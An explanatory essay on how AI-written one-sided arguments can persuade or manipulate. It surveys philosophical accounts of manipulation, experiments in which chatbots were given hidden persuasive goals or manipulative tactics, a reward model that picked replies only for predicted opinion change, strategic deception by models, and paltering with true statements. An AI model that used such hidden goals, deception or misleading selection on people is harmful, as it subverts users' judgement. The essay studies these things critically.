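# Persuasion and Manipulation in One-Sided Arguments Written by AI

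## One-sided argument by AI: the terms and how the text is produced

Large language models are AI systems that write by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Anyone can ask one for a speech in favour of a new tax or a leaflet against a local candidate and get a fluent case within seconds. A company or campaign can also set up a chatbot to argue for its position with everyone who uses it. Experiments have found that such text shifts people's opinions, so it matters whether it does so by fair means. Philosophers have debated for decades how to distinguish persuasion from manipulation, and AI developers and lawmakers now have to do so in practice.

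### The terms

A one-sided argument is a text that gives the reasons for one position, or against one opponent, and leaves out or plays down the rest. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that used opposing sets of such texts on the same policies. In one set, the case for letting British police use live facial recognition in public places was that it helps officers find missing children and arrest wanted people quickly. In the other, the case against it was that the technology has put innocent people in jail, makes more mistakes with women and people of colour, and discourages protest. All of these points could be true at once, but someone who read only one set would miss the reasons on the other side.

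The remaining terms describe ways of influencing people. Suppose a man wants his friend to stop smoking.

- **Rational persuasion** is influence through reasons and evidence that the audience can examine and reject. He tells her that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer and heart disease, and she can look this up and make up her own mind.
- **Manipulation** is influence that works by getting round or impairing a person's judgement, though accounts differ on what this takes. He keeps telling her that she is hopeless at decisions about her health, until she doubts herself enough to do whatever he advises.
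- **Deception** means deliberately causing a false belief, by a false statement or by a true one. He claims that a single puff causes brain damage. Or he remarks that two smokers on their street died last year, which is true, and leaves out that they died in a car crash.
- **Coercion** means forcing a choice through threats or pressure that a person cannot reasonably resist. He threatens to hurt her unless she hands over the cigarettes.

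The legal philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished coercion, which changes what a person can choose, from manipulation, which interferes with how she chooses. Robert Noggle quotes him on this distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018).

Whether a message appeals to emotion does not neatly separate persuasion from manipulation. *Must Read*, a 2025 survey by Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, includes a sample anti-smoking message in which the smoker is asked to think of the pain her illness would cause her family. The message appeals to fear and guilt, but it also draws attention to something relevant to the decision. Noggle similarly writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when people learn nothing new from them.

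Researchers also disagree about the word "persuasion". Some reserve it for rational influence. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses it for any influence on belief or action that a person could in theory resist. This definition covers both rational persuasion and manipulation, and it counts deception as a type of manipulation. Most research on AI uses the word in this broad sense, so a finding that a chatbot is "persuasive" doesn't show whether the chatbot gave people good reasons or exploited their weaknesses.

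The word "deliberately" in the definition of deception is hard to apply to text written by a machine, because researchers dispute whether language models have beliefs or intentions. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, describe two ways around this. Researchers can ignore intention and count every output that is false or leaves people with false beliefs, but this groups random errors with systematic ones. Or they can check what the misleading output depends on. If a model gives true answers under one instruction and misleading answers under another, Jones and Bergen call this strategic deception, regardless of what is happening inside the model. The problem is much smaller when a person wrote the instruction to mislead, since that person supplies the intention.

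### Why arguing one side is not in itself dishonest

A barrister defending a client leaves out the weaknesses of the defence. Everyone in court accepts this because they understand her role and the prosecutor will point out those weaknesses. Competitive debaters often argue for a side the organisers assigned them, and a campaigner on the doorstep wears the party's badge. In each case, listeners know they are hearing one side and expect someone else to argue the other.

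This knowledge protects the listener. Noggle discusses the everyday tactic of exaggerating the advantages of one option and understating those of another, and he suggests that it probably works best on someone who mistakes the speaker for an objective adviser. A juror knows that a barrister is not one, so she can discount what she hears and has a reason to ask what is missing.

A barrister who invents evidence deceives the court, even though everyone knows she is arguing for one side. Selecting facts can also do damage, even when every statement is true. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who follows good advice and feeds a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The harm comes from missing information rather than bad reasoning. Jones and Bergen treat the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line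 between rational persuasion and manipulation. Assessing a one-sided text therefore includes asking whether the audience can tell that it is one-sided and whether they will hear the other side.

### How a model comes to argue a side

A model learns to argue in the first stage of training, when developers train it on hundreds of billions of words or more. Some of that text consists of people trying to persuade one another, and from it the model learns patterns of argument, rhetoric and emotional language for all kinds of causes. After this stage it can draw on arguments for both sides of most public disputes, but it has not been instructed to argue for either.

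An instruction then fixes the position. It may come from the user, who asks for a speech against a new bypass, for example, or from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's messages. The business or researcher running the chatbot usually writes the system prompt, and the user usually does not see it. In three large experiments on British political opinion, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave each model a stance to defend and one of eight approaches. These included telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values, and the simplest was just an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Akbulut and colleagues wrote two kinds of system prompt, each with a hidden goal. In one kind, they told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other,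 they left the tactics open and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive.

The model then produces text that is likely to follow from the instruction and the conversation so far, rather than looking up arguments in a file. After a request for a case against the bypass, the likely text consists of objections to the bypass, and arguments in favour appear mostly to be rebutted. Some chatbots can also search the web. The software then adds passages from the pages it finds to the model's input, and the model can draw on them. With or without search, models often produce plausible claims that are untrue, even when nobody has asked for anything false. Researchers call this error hallucination.

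Through post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, developers influence the model's tone, which requests it refuses, and how many caveats it adds. Two models with much the same knowledge can therefore respond differently to the same request, one with a polemic and the other with a cautious overview. Developers also decide which habits a user can switch off. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, includes defaults that users or developers can override. The blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the user-level rules, which include assuming an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. Under those rules, the model should give a balanced answer to a plain question about the bypass, but write a speech against it if the user asks for one.

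Adding a reward model, a second model trained to score replies, can make a chatbot more persuasive than an instruction alone does. Hackenburg and colleagues built one from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the other person's opinion, given the dialogue so far. In later experiments, the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies at every turn, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

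This procedure selects among drafts without changing the model that writes them, so it has little effect when the drafts are all similar. The score matters more for the question of manipulation because it predicts a change of opinion and has no separate term for truth or fairness. An invented statistic can therefore score as high as a sound reason. Developers can also use such scores to retrain the writing model itself. Jones and Bergen worry that a model trained this way could find ways to persuade that its human operators cannot understand.

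### Who asked for the argument, and who hears it

One-sided text from a model reaches people in three situations, and they differ in what the audience can know.

In the first, a person asks the model for a speech and delivers it, so the model's role is close to a speechwriter's. The speaker can check the claims and cut the worst lines, and the audience knows whom to hold responsible. El-Sayed and colleagues count this as AI persuasion when the person uses the text word for word, as in a campaign message, but exclude general advice on how to be persuasive.

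El-Sayed and colleagues see a new kind of risk when a chatbot argues with the reader directly, because the model can adjust its approach to each reply, a long exchange can shift someone in steps too small to notice, and there are far too many conversations for people to review. A chatbot that carries a party's name and openly argues for its policies is still fairly similar to a door-to-door canvasser. But when a chatbot has a hidden goal, like those in the DeepMind experiment, the reader does not know to discount its arguments as one-sided.

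Finally, a model may slant an answer without being asked to. For example, someone who asks what rent control does to housing supply may expect a summary and get mostly one camp's arguments. The slant may come from the training data or from post-training, possibly without anyone having chosen it. According to the press report *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, OpenAI's bias tests check for one-sided coverage of contested topics, among other behaviours. A barrister's one-sidedness is excusable because the audience expects advocacy, but this reader asked for information and has no reason to expect it. To tell an accidental slant from a hidden instruction to take sides, the reader would need at least to see the system prompt.

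### How studies measure influence

To find out whether a text changes minds, researchers usually ask people for their opinions twice. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk with a chatbot or read a message, then rate the statement again. A change between the two ratings is weak evidence by itself, because people's ratings also change when nobody is trying to persuade them. Researchers therefore randomly assign some participants to a control group that gets no persuasive message or conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. If people who talked with the chatbot end at 58 and the control group ends at 50, the effect is 8 percentage points.

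Percentage points are easy to confuse with per cent. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a prompt that stressed facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.60 percentage points, and the simplest prompt moved it by 8.34. The first was 27% more persuasive, a difference of 2.26 points. These averages also don't show how the change is spread across people, since an effect of 8 points could mean that everyone shifted slightly or that a few people shifted a great deal.

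Some studies count people instead of points and report an odds ratio. Akbulut and colleagues looked at participants who initially opposed the side of a policy question that the study was promoting, and counted how many crossed the midpoint of the scale. Of the 508 who talked with a model that had no instruction to use manipulative tactics, 232 crossed and 276 did not, which gives odds of 232 to 276, or 0.84. In the comparison group of 553, 174 crossed and 379 did not, for odds of 0.46. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.83, where 1 would mean no difference. The share who crossed was 46% in the first group and 31% in the second, so about one and a half times as large a share changed sides, not 83% more. Counting crossings also ignores the size of the change, so a move from 49 to 51 counts but a move from 10 to 45 does not.

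The measured effect also depends on what the control group did. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the control group had no persuasive conversation, so the effect captures the chatbot's whole influence. In the DeepMind study, the comparison group read cards that were themselves one-sided. Its odds ratios therefore measure what a conversation with the model adds to reading a slanted text, and they would probably have been higher against a group that read nothing. Besides measuring opinions, the DeepMind study asked participants whether they would sign a petition or give up part of their payment for a cause. Participants learned only afterwards that the organisations were fictitious.

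None of these figures separates manipulation from good argument, so Akbulut and colleagues measure both propensity and efficacy. Propensity is the share of a model's replies that contain at least one manipulative cue, which is a tactic on a fixed list, such as appealing to fear or maligning a group. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change after talking with the model, compared with the control group. It includes changes caused by sound arguments as well as manipulative ones.

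## What makes influence manipulative: the philosophical accounts

To know how much of a chatbot's effect comes from manipulation, we need a way to recognise manipulation. Philosophers have proposed several accounts, which they test mainly on examples. An account fails if it excludes something that almost everyone would call manipulation, or if it includes something harmless. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle starts from ten tactics that one person might use on another, including guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and making the other person doubt their own judgement. Philosophers disagree about what all of these tactics have in common.

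Noggle also separates what manipulation is from when it is wrong. Suppose Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, an interrogator, plays on her emotions to find out where it is. He manipulates her, but many people would say he is right to do so. Similarly, the fact that a text is manipulative usually counts against it, but does not settle whether someone should have written it.

### Bypassing or subverting reason

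Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, writes that the dominant view among philosophers is that a manipulator bypasses or subverts the other person's rational capacities. These are the abilities to revise beliefs in light of logic and new information, to weigh options against one's own values, and to act on the result. A subliminal message that made people buy a drink without their noticing would bypass all of them. But subliminal advertising probably doesn't work nearly that well. Tonya, too, still thinks about what to do, whichever tactic Irving uses.

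Gorin gives an example closer to political speech. A presidential candidate who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture at public events to win over religious conservatives. They infer that he is like them and vote for him. He has plausibly manipulated them, but he relied on their reasoning to do it, since his plan works only if they draw that inference.

A defender of the view can appeal to the word "subverts". If officials frighten the public through a friendly press and then introduce a security bill, people will probably give safety too much weight when they judge the bill, so the officials have interfered with their reasoning. But some manipulators only exploit an existing weakness. In another of Gorin's cases, a doctor wants a ninety-year-old patient to stop asking for an expensive treatment. He tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she decides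 it is too risky. Both figures are true, and he has not frightened or confused her beforehand. He has used the common tendency to judge the same odds differently depending on the wording.

Gorin's most surprising case involves no such weakness. Jacques is convinced that without God his life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, who reflects on them, accepts them and takes his own life. Gorin concludes that a person can manipulate someone using only good reasons or sound arguments. He considers the reply that reason is supposed to track the reasons a person really has, and that Jacques had no good reason to die. One could also say that James did something terrible but did not manipulate Jacques. Either way, we could not learn why James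 chose his arguments by judging their quality.

The account becomes far too broad if it treats every non-rational influence as manipulative. Dressing smartly for a job interview would then be manipulative, since one good suit is poor evidence of what someone is like on an ordinary day. Asking someone to imagine being treated the way she is about to treat another person would also be manipulative. Noggle considers treating some appeals to emotion as rational, but then we need to know which ones, and that is close to the question the account was supposed to answer.

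### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. More fully, a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is covert if the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her. People usually know when someone is trying to persuade or coerce them, but those who discover that they were manipulated feel played. The paper followed the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that critics accused of profiling voters and aiming advertisements at their psychological weak points.

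This account deals well with a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level so that customers take it without thinking. Susser and colleagues find this plausibly manipulative, though perhaps justified by its benefits. They do not consider nutrition labels manipulative, which encourage people to slow down and reflect.

However, some manipulation happens openly. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* takes one example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York City, and her father thinks the city is too dangerous. Over a weekend he tells her repeatedly that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. In Klenk's own example, a woman who works in online marketing sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she begins to doubt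 her plan not to have children.

In reply to cases like Janice's, Susser and colleagues suspect that an open guilt trip is usually a covert one that failed, and they argue that people who know about an influence can take it into account like any other. This reply does not fit Janice's father well, because his method works even if she sees what he is doing.

Klenk adds that if manipulation has to stay hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride stops being a manipulator as soon as the buyer notices. Whether he manipulates her would then depend on how alert she is, and a buyer who failed to notice would seem partly to blame. Susser and colleagues write that what matters is whether the manipulator tries to stay hidden, which softens the objection, but they also write that a manipulator has succeeded only if the target is unaware. On this account, disclosure is important but not sufficient.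 A label on a party's chatbot would reveal whose side it argues, but readers could still miss the methods it uses on them.

### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares manipulation to adjusting a person's three psychological levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each has its own standards. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones relevant to the matter at hand. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to what is important. Manipulating someone means trying to make her fall short of these standards.

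The account covers many cases that involve no lie. A charity's fundraisers manipulate donors if they don't mention how much of the money goes to their own salaries. Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, manipulates Othello with insinuations and a misplaced handkerchief. Noggle also describes two friends whose picnic falls through because a third has to cancel. Some disappointment is reasonable, but one of the two secretly dislikes her and manipulates the other by trying to stir up anger at her.

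This gives a workable test for emotional appeals. Fear of an approaching tornado is fitting, so a warning that causes that fear is not manipulative. It is manipulative to try to win an argument with a partner about where to spend the holidays by reminding her that she may lose her job, because her anxiety about the job has nothing to do with the holidays.

Nagging and peer pressure are harder to fit into this account. A parent who gives in to a teenager's tenth request for a new phone may have no false beliefs or inappropriate feelings. Noggle's 2025 theory, the Mistake Account, is meant to cover such cases. According to his summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is a mistake, as a false belief is. It is still open to dispute whether pressure works this way.

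Philosophers also disagree about whose standards determine whether influence is manipulative. In his 1996 paper, Noggle judges influence by what the influencer is trying to do, so on his account a fanatic who spreads baseless fears that he shares is not manipulating anyone. Other philosophers ask whether the belief or emotion is in fact faulty, and for them the fanatic's sincerity makes no difference. Noggle concedes that reasonable people often disagree about which emotion a situation calls for. Much political disagreement is of this kind.

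Barnhill's 2014 definition, which Noggle quotes in the encyclopedia, adds a condition about the target's interests. On this definition, a manipulator makes someone fall short of such ideals in ways that typically aren't in her self-interest, or probably aren't in the circumstances. If a friend tells a nervous speaker that her talk is better than it is, the speaker ends up with a false belief, but the confidence probably helps her, so this may not count as manipulation. A manipulator who means well can still meet the condition, because it concerns what happens to the target.

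Noggle describes a case that challenges this condition. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. She is better off as a result, but it still seems natural to say that he manipulated her and that he should have found another way if there was one. Barnhill's condition may still count this as manipulation because it includes the word "typically", and tactics of that kind usually do harm people.

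### Indifference to the audience's reasons

On Klenk's own account, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it will show that person any reasons she has for doing so. A car salesman may honestly believe that a car suits a customer. He is still manipulating her if he tells her to imagine her colleagues' faces when she drives up in it and does not care whether this shows her any reason to buy it.

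Klenk first called this carelessness. The word made people think of laziness, but many manipulators plan with great care, so Klenk now calls it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation*.

The account explains why the guilt trip by Janice's father is no less manipulative when he is open about it. It also explains Gorin's example of the cousins, in which James chose strong arguments because they would work on Jacques and would presumably have forged a letter if that had worked better.

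A drawback of the account is its breadth. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate small children, who cannot yet follow the reasons, and that coercion may be a form of manipulation. He uses the word neutrally and leaves the question of wrongness for later. That is consistent, but it leaves unanswered the difficult question of which cases to object to. The account is also hard to apply, because two people could give the same speech word for word, one hoping to inform and the other ready to use any trick, and a listener would have no way to tell them apart.

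### Doubts about a single definition

Some philosophers treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote one of the earliest accounts, described a patient who takes a drug mainly because the doctor will be upset if he refuses. This view accounts for nagging and emotional blackmail, but not for Iago, who tricks Othello rather than pressuring him. Others therefore define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, which covers more cases but doesn't explain why both count as manipulation.

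Two books from 2025 do without a precise definition. Shlomo Cohen's opening chapter, *An Elusive Concept* (2025), argues that no combination of rational persuasion, deception and coercion yields a good theory of manipulation. According to Noggle's entry, Cohen instead holds that cases of manipulation resemble one another in various ways, and that in all of them it makes sense to picture one person operating another like a machine. An influence is closer to the clearest cases the more it exploits weaknesses, hides how it works, has effects the target does not want, or departs from what people expect in the situation, but there is no sharp border between manipulation and other influence. Cohen denies that manipulation is typically bad, because he includes the small emotional adjustments that help people get along, such as soothing someone's insecurities.

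The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a more practical aim. He proposes a legal right against manipulation and applies it to AI and deepfakes, among other things. He doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept precisely, but he argues that a rough definition is enough for the law if it picks out the forms of manipulation that governments should regulate.

### One speech in four versions

An invented example shows where the accounts differ. Councillor Reed voted for a bus lane on Mill Road and is standing for re-election. A resident speaks at a public meeting and begins by saying that she is campaigning for Reed's opponent. Here are four versions of what she might say next.

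- **Version A.** The morning drive along Mill Road takes four minutes longer than before. She gives the council's traffic survey as her source and explains where to find it. She does not mention that the buses are now faster.
- **Version B.** Takings in the Mill Road shops fell by 15% in the three months after the lane opened. This is correct. She knows that a burst water main closed the road for most of that time, and that takings recovered once it reopened with the lane in place. She leaves this out.
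- **Version C.** Six weeks before the vote, Reed went to a lunch paid for by the bus company. This is also correct, and she wants listeners to conclude that the company bought Reed's vote. She knows that it was an annual charity lunch and that every councillor went, including those who voted against the lane.
- **Version D.** Reed's supporters despise anyone who needs a car. She asks listeners to picture their own mother dying in an ambulance stuck in the traffic. She knows that ambulances can use the bus lane.

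The table gives the most natural verdict of each account on whether a version is manipulative.

| Account | Version A | Version B | Version C | Version D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subverting reason | No | Arguable | Arguable | Yes |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | Yes | Only if listeners miss how the fear affects them |
| Faulty mental state | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faulty state against the listener's interest | Probably not | Probably | Probably | Probably |
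| Indifference to reasons | Depends on why she chose it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Version A is the kind of speech people expect at an election meeting, but it could still count as manipulative. Noggle's 1996 paper treats deliberately omitting relevant information as manipulative, and the faster buses are relevant. If that rule applied to every omission, all one-sided argument would be manipulation. The resident's best defence is that she is not trying to keep anyone ignorant, since she has declared her side and everyone knows what a bus lane is for. On Klenk's account, she is not being manipulative if she chose the survey because it gives people a reason to vote against Reed, but she is if she would just as happily have used version D and merely thought this audience would respond better to the survey.

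Her declared partisanship protects the audience much less in version B. Listeners can guess that there are arguments for bus lanes, but not that a water main burst. They may reason well from what they hear, so it is arguable whether she has subverted their reasoning or just given them misleading information. Susser and colleagues need not settle that, because they count planting a false belief as a way of influencing people covertly.

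What she knows also matters. If she had never heard about the water main, the audience would leave with the same false belief, but she would not have tried to mislead them. Her argument would then not be manipulative on Noggle's 1996 account, but it would be if manipulation depended only on whether the resulting belief is faulty.

The accounts treat version C much as they treat version B, although version C uses a true statement to create a false impression. They disagree most about version D. Everyone in the room can hear the insults and the appeal to fear, so someone who strictly believes that manipulation must be hidden has trouble calling it manipulation. Noggle would still call it manipulation because the fear does not fit the facts. If ambulances could not get through, the fear would be reasonable, and only the remark about Reed's supporters would still count against her.

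Barnhill's condition is hard to apply to political speech. A bus passenger who turns against Reed because of version B may lose a faster journey, while a driver who does the same may save four minutes every morning. It would be odd if the speech manipulated only the passenger. The best answer is probably that false beliefs about candidates are typically bad for voters, even if a particular voter benefits from one.

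### When the text comes from a model

Suppose the resident asks a chatbot for a speech against Reed over the bus lane, and the chatbot produces version C. She believes the insinuation and reads it out. The listeners are just as misled as before, but perhaps nobody intended to mislead them. Noggle's 1996 account requires an attempt, and Susser and colleagues require intention. On either view, a model without intentions does not manipulate anyone by itself.

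Some philosophers think that even people can manipulate without consciously intending to. Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate through a mixture of intent and recklessness, by aiming to get her way and not caring how. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. It seems right to say that Joan is trying to make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend to.

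Noggle's encyclopedia entry discusses an algorithm that tries out different versions of a web page and keeps whichever ones increase votes for a candidate. It could easily settle on features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. We could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and deny that the algorithm manipulates. Noggle expects many people to dislike both options. Other philosophers say that such systems manipulate in a looser sense, or that their influence is "manipulation-like". We could also blame the designer for not taking enough care to prevent it.

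Klenk's account is easier to adapt to machines than the others, but it is implausible if taken literally. A model with no concerns is indifferent to everyone's reasons, so even its accurate answers would be manipulative. The account is more plausible if the test is whether anything in the way the system works favours showing people reasons. The reward model in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues would fail that test, because it chose replies only for their predicted effect on opinion, much as James chose his arguments. The problem of evidence is smaller here than with a human speaker, since researchers can inspect the rule that selects the replies.

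Who is responsible depends on where the insinuation came from. Jones and Bergen distinguish three possible sources: an instruction, a reward for persuading, and the training data. If the resident had asked the chatbot to hint at corruption, she would be the manipulator, using the model as her tool. If a developer had trained the model to persuade without checking its accuracy, Baron's recklessness would describe the developer better than it describes her. If the insinuation came from the training data, the developer would face the weaker charge of failing to test for it. The resident is still responsible for reading out an accusation she did not check.

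In the draft paper *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna also looks for intention in the people who deploy AI, which he treats as a persuasive technology like radio or television. They persuade rationally if they use it to give people reasons and intend people to change their minds because of those reasons. McKenna admits that the case is harder when deployers don't know which reasons the system is giving. This is normal when a chatbot holds thousands of conversations. But if a campaign never checks what its chatbot tells people, it can hardly claim to care whether they hear good reasons.

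### Whether AI persuasion is a danger even when it is fair

McKenna wrote his paper partly to answer the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who in 2024 warned of what he called "hypersuasion". As McKenna describes the worry, AI systems will be significantly more persuasive than people, and serious social and political problems are likely to follow. McKenna finds this alarmist. He cites an experiment by Hui Bai and colleagues in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote political messages about as persuasive as those written by people. Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that the later GPT-4 also only matched human debaters when it had no information about its opponent, but did better than they did when it had basic information such as age, gender and politics. McKenna adds that persuasion is difficult for anyone, since people are quick to notice signs that a speaker does not have their interests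 at heart.

That evidence comes from outdated models, so it cannot show that AI will stay on par with people. McKenna's other arguments do not depend on it. He sees nothing irrational in changing one's mind because a chatbot gave good arguments. Someone who becomes less sure about raising taxes on the rich after weighing such arguments is responding to evidence. McKenna also sees no general reason to trust people more than models. People often judge an argument by its source, and models make things up, but people also lie and make mistakes.

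He does worry about volume and control. A chatbot will argue that eating meat is wrong and then, if asked, that it is fine. McKenna compares this to the sophists of ancient Greece, who taught argument for money and had a reputation for arguing any side. People need to hear good arguments on several sides of a question, and producing them used to take time and effort. Now someone with enough resources can generate huge numbers of them in minutes. A campaign could send out ten thousand speeches against the bus lane, each as accurate and open as version A, and leave residents with a distorted picture of the dispute.

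None of the accounts of manipulation would cover this, because they each apply to one act of influence at a time. The other side can use a chatbot too, and in a dispute over a bus lane that may be enough to restore the balance. McKenna worries that the few companies able to build the leading models could end up deciding which arguments the public hears most, even if they mean well.

He also doubts that agreed rules for fair AI persuasion would end the argument. Suppose the rules allowed only true premises, and a health authority used a chatbot to encourage people to take a new vaccine. People who distrusted the vaccine would deny that the premises were true, and the chatbot itself would be disputed too.

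## How a case made only of true statements can mislead

A rule that allowed only true premises would also not stop a writer from leaving out evidence for the other side. A reader could check every sentence of a one-sided argument, find no errors, and still come away with a badly mistaken view.

### Ten pieces of evidence

Suppose a voter wants to know whether a mayor has done a good job. At first she thinks both answers equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. Ten pieces of evidence bear on the question, such as an audit, a school inspection and figures on road repairs. Six are favourable to the mayor and four are unfavourable. Each favourable piece doubles the odds that the mayor has done well, and each unfavourable piece halves them. Assume the pieces are independent, so the voter can multiply their effects.

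If the voter hears all ten, the odds double six times and halve four times, ending at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Now suppose she hears from only one side, which tells her only true and relevant things, and she takes them at face value. If an opponent of the mayor tells her only about the four unfavourable pieces, the odds halve four times, to 1 to 16, or about 6%. If the mayor's own campaign tells her only about the six favourable pieces, the odds rise to 64 to 1, or about 98%.

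The voter can do better if she knows that there are ten pieces and that the opponent would have used every unfavourable one. Having heard only four, she can infer that the other six favour the mayor. That brings her back to 80%, even though she hasn't heard them.

### When listeners can see through selection

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a general version of this result for a salesman and a buyer. The salesman has several pieces of data about his product and earns more commission the more the buyer purchases. He can withhold data or describe it vaguely, but he cannot misreport it, perhaps because the law forbids false advertising. The buyer knows the salesman's motives and takes them into account. Milgrom showed that when each responds sensibly to the other, the salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase.

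The salesman can always show all his data, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full data would. A rational buyer who understands his strategy also can't be too optimistic on average. Since her opinion is never too low and is right on average, it must be right every time.

The buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman withholds, so a salesman with good data reveals it to avoid being mistaken for one with poor data. A salesman with mediocre data has the same reason to reveal his. Only a salesman with the worst possible data gains nothing by revealing it.

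The result depends on strong assumptions. Milgrom notes that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Voters can rarely do that. Suppose our voter thinks it equally likely that there are ten pieces of evidence about the mayor or only four. If the opponent presents four unfavourable pieces and stops, the voter can't tell whether he is hiding six favourable ones or has nothing left to report.

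What the voter should believe depends on how often each kind of mayor produces each kind of evidence. If each piece of evidence is favourable two times in three for a good mayor and one time in three for a bad one, it doubles or halves the odds as before. With ten pieces, exactly four are unfavourable for 22.8% of good mayors and 5.7% of bad ones. With only four pieces, all four are unfavourable for 1.2% of good mayors and 19.8% of bad ones. The totals are 24.0 for good mayors and 25.4 for bad ones, so she should put the chance that the mayor is good at about 49%, almost where she started.

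Limits on time and attention also weaken the result. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman shows her the most favourable pieces that fit, and she can infer only that the rest are no better. If the mayor's opponent has time for just four points, a voter who hears four unfavourable ones learns only that there are at least four. This is true of 44% of good mayors and 98% of bad ones, so she should put the probability that the mayor is good at 31%.

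| What the voter hears and knows | Probability that the mayor has done well |
|---|---|
| All ten pieces | 80% |
| Four unfavourable pieces, taken at face value | 6% |
| The same four, knowing that there are ten and that the opponent would use every unfavourable one | 80% |
| The same four, thinking that there may be ten or only four | 49% |
| The same four, knowing that there are ten but that the opponent had time for only four | 31% |

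In the last two cases, the voter reasons perfectly and knows that the speaker is partisan, but she still ends up far from 80%. A label on a party's chatbot would have the same weakness, because people would know to discount what they hear but not by how much. An opposing speaker would help more. If the mayor's campaign presents the six favourable pieces after the opponent has presented the other four, even a voter who takes everything at face value arrives at 80%.

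This assumes that the facts are true. If a speaker can invent evidence, or a language model hallucinates it, readers can no longer infer from what was left out that there was nothing better to offer.

### Choosing what to investigate

A speaker can also influence people by choosing what to find out. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants to decide correctly. Both start out believing there is a 30% chance the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides what kind of investigation to run but has to report the result honestly.

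If 30 of 100 such defendants are guilty, an investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor can get more convictions by choosing a less precise investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each person it implicates has a 50% chance of being guilty, so a judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence will convict all 60, even though she knows how the investigation works and that only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

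The evidence doesn't increase the number of correct decisions the judge makes. She correctly convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent people, but she would also have been right 70 times if she had acquitted everyone without any investigation.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the judge's average belief across all possible results must equal the belief she started with. In the example, she thinks guilt is 50% likely in 60 cases and impossible in 40, which averages to the 30% she started with. The prosecutor cannot make her more suspicious on average, but he can maximize how often she is suspicious enough to convict.

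Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and assumes that the audience understands how the information was produced. By that definition, the prosecutor only persuaded the judge, and he gave her no false beliefs. He may still be a manipulator on Klenk's account, because he designed the investigation to produce convictions and did not care whether it helped her decide well. A campaign can do something similar when it commissions a study or chooses which documents its chatbot can search. It can report every result accurately and still have chosen an inquiry that would probably help its side.

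### Misleading truths

Speakers sometimes choose a true statement because it will lead people to a false conclusion. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) calls this paltering and gives the example of a 1998 television interview in which Bill Clinton said of Monica Lewinsky that "there is not a sexual relationship". The relationship had ended months earlier, so the present tense was accurate, but many viewers concluded that there had never been one. Paltering differs from omission because the speaker actively creates the false impression. The remark about the bus company's lunch in Version C of the speech against Councillor Reed is another example.

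Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, seems to be common. Rogers and colleagues surveyed 184 executives taking a negotiation course at Harvard Business School. Of these, 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, while 21% said they told outright lies that often. About a third considered their palters honest, and 5% considered their lies honest.

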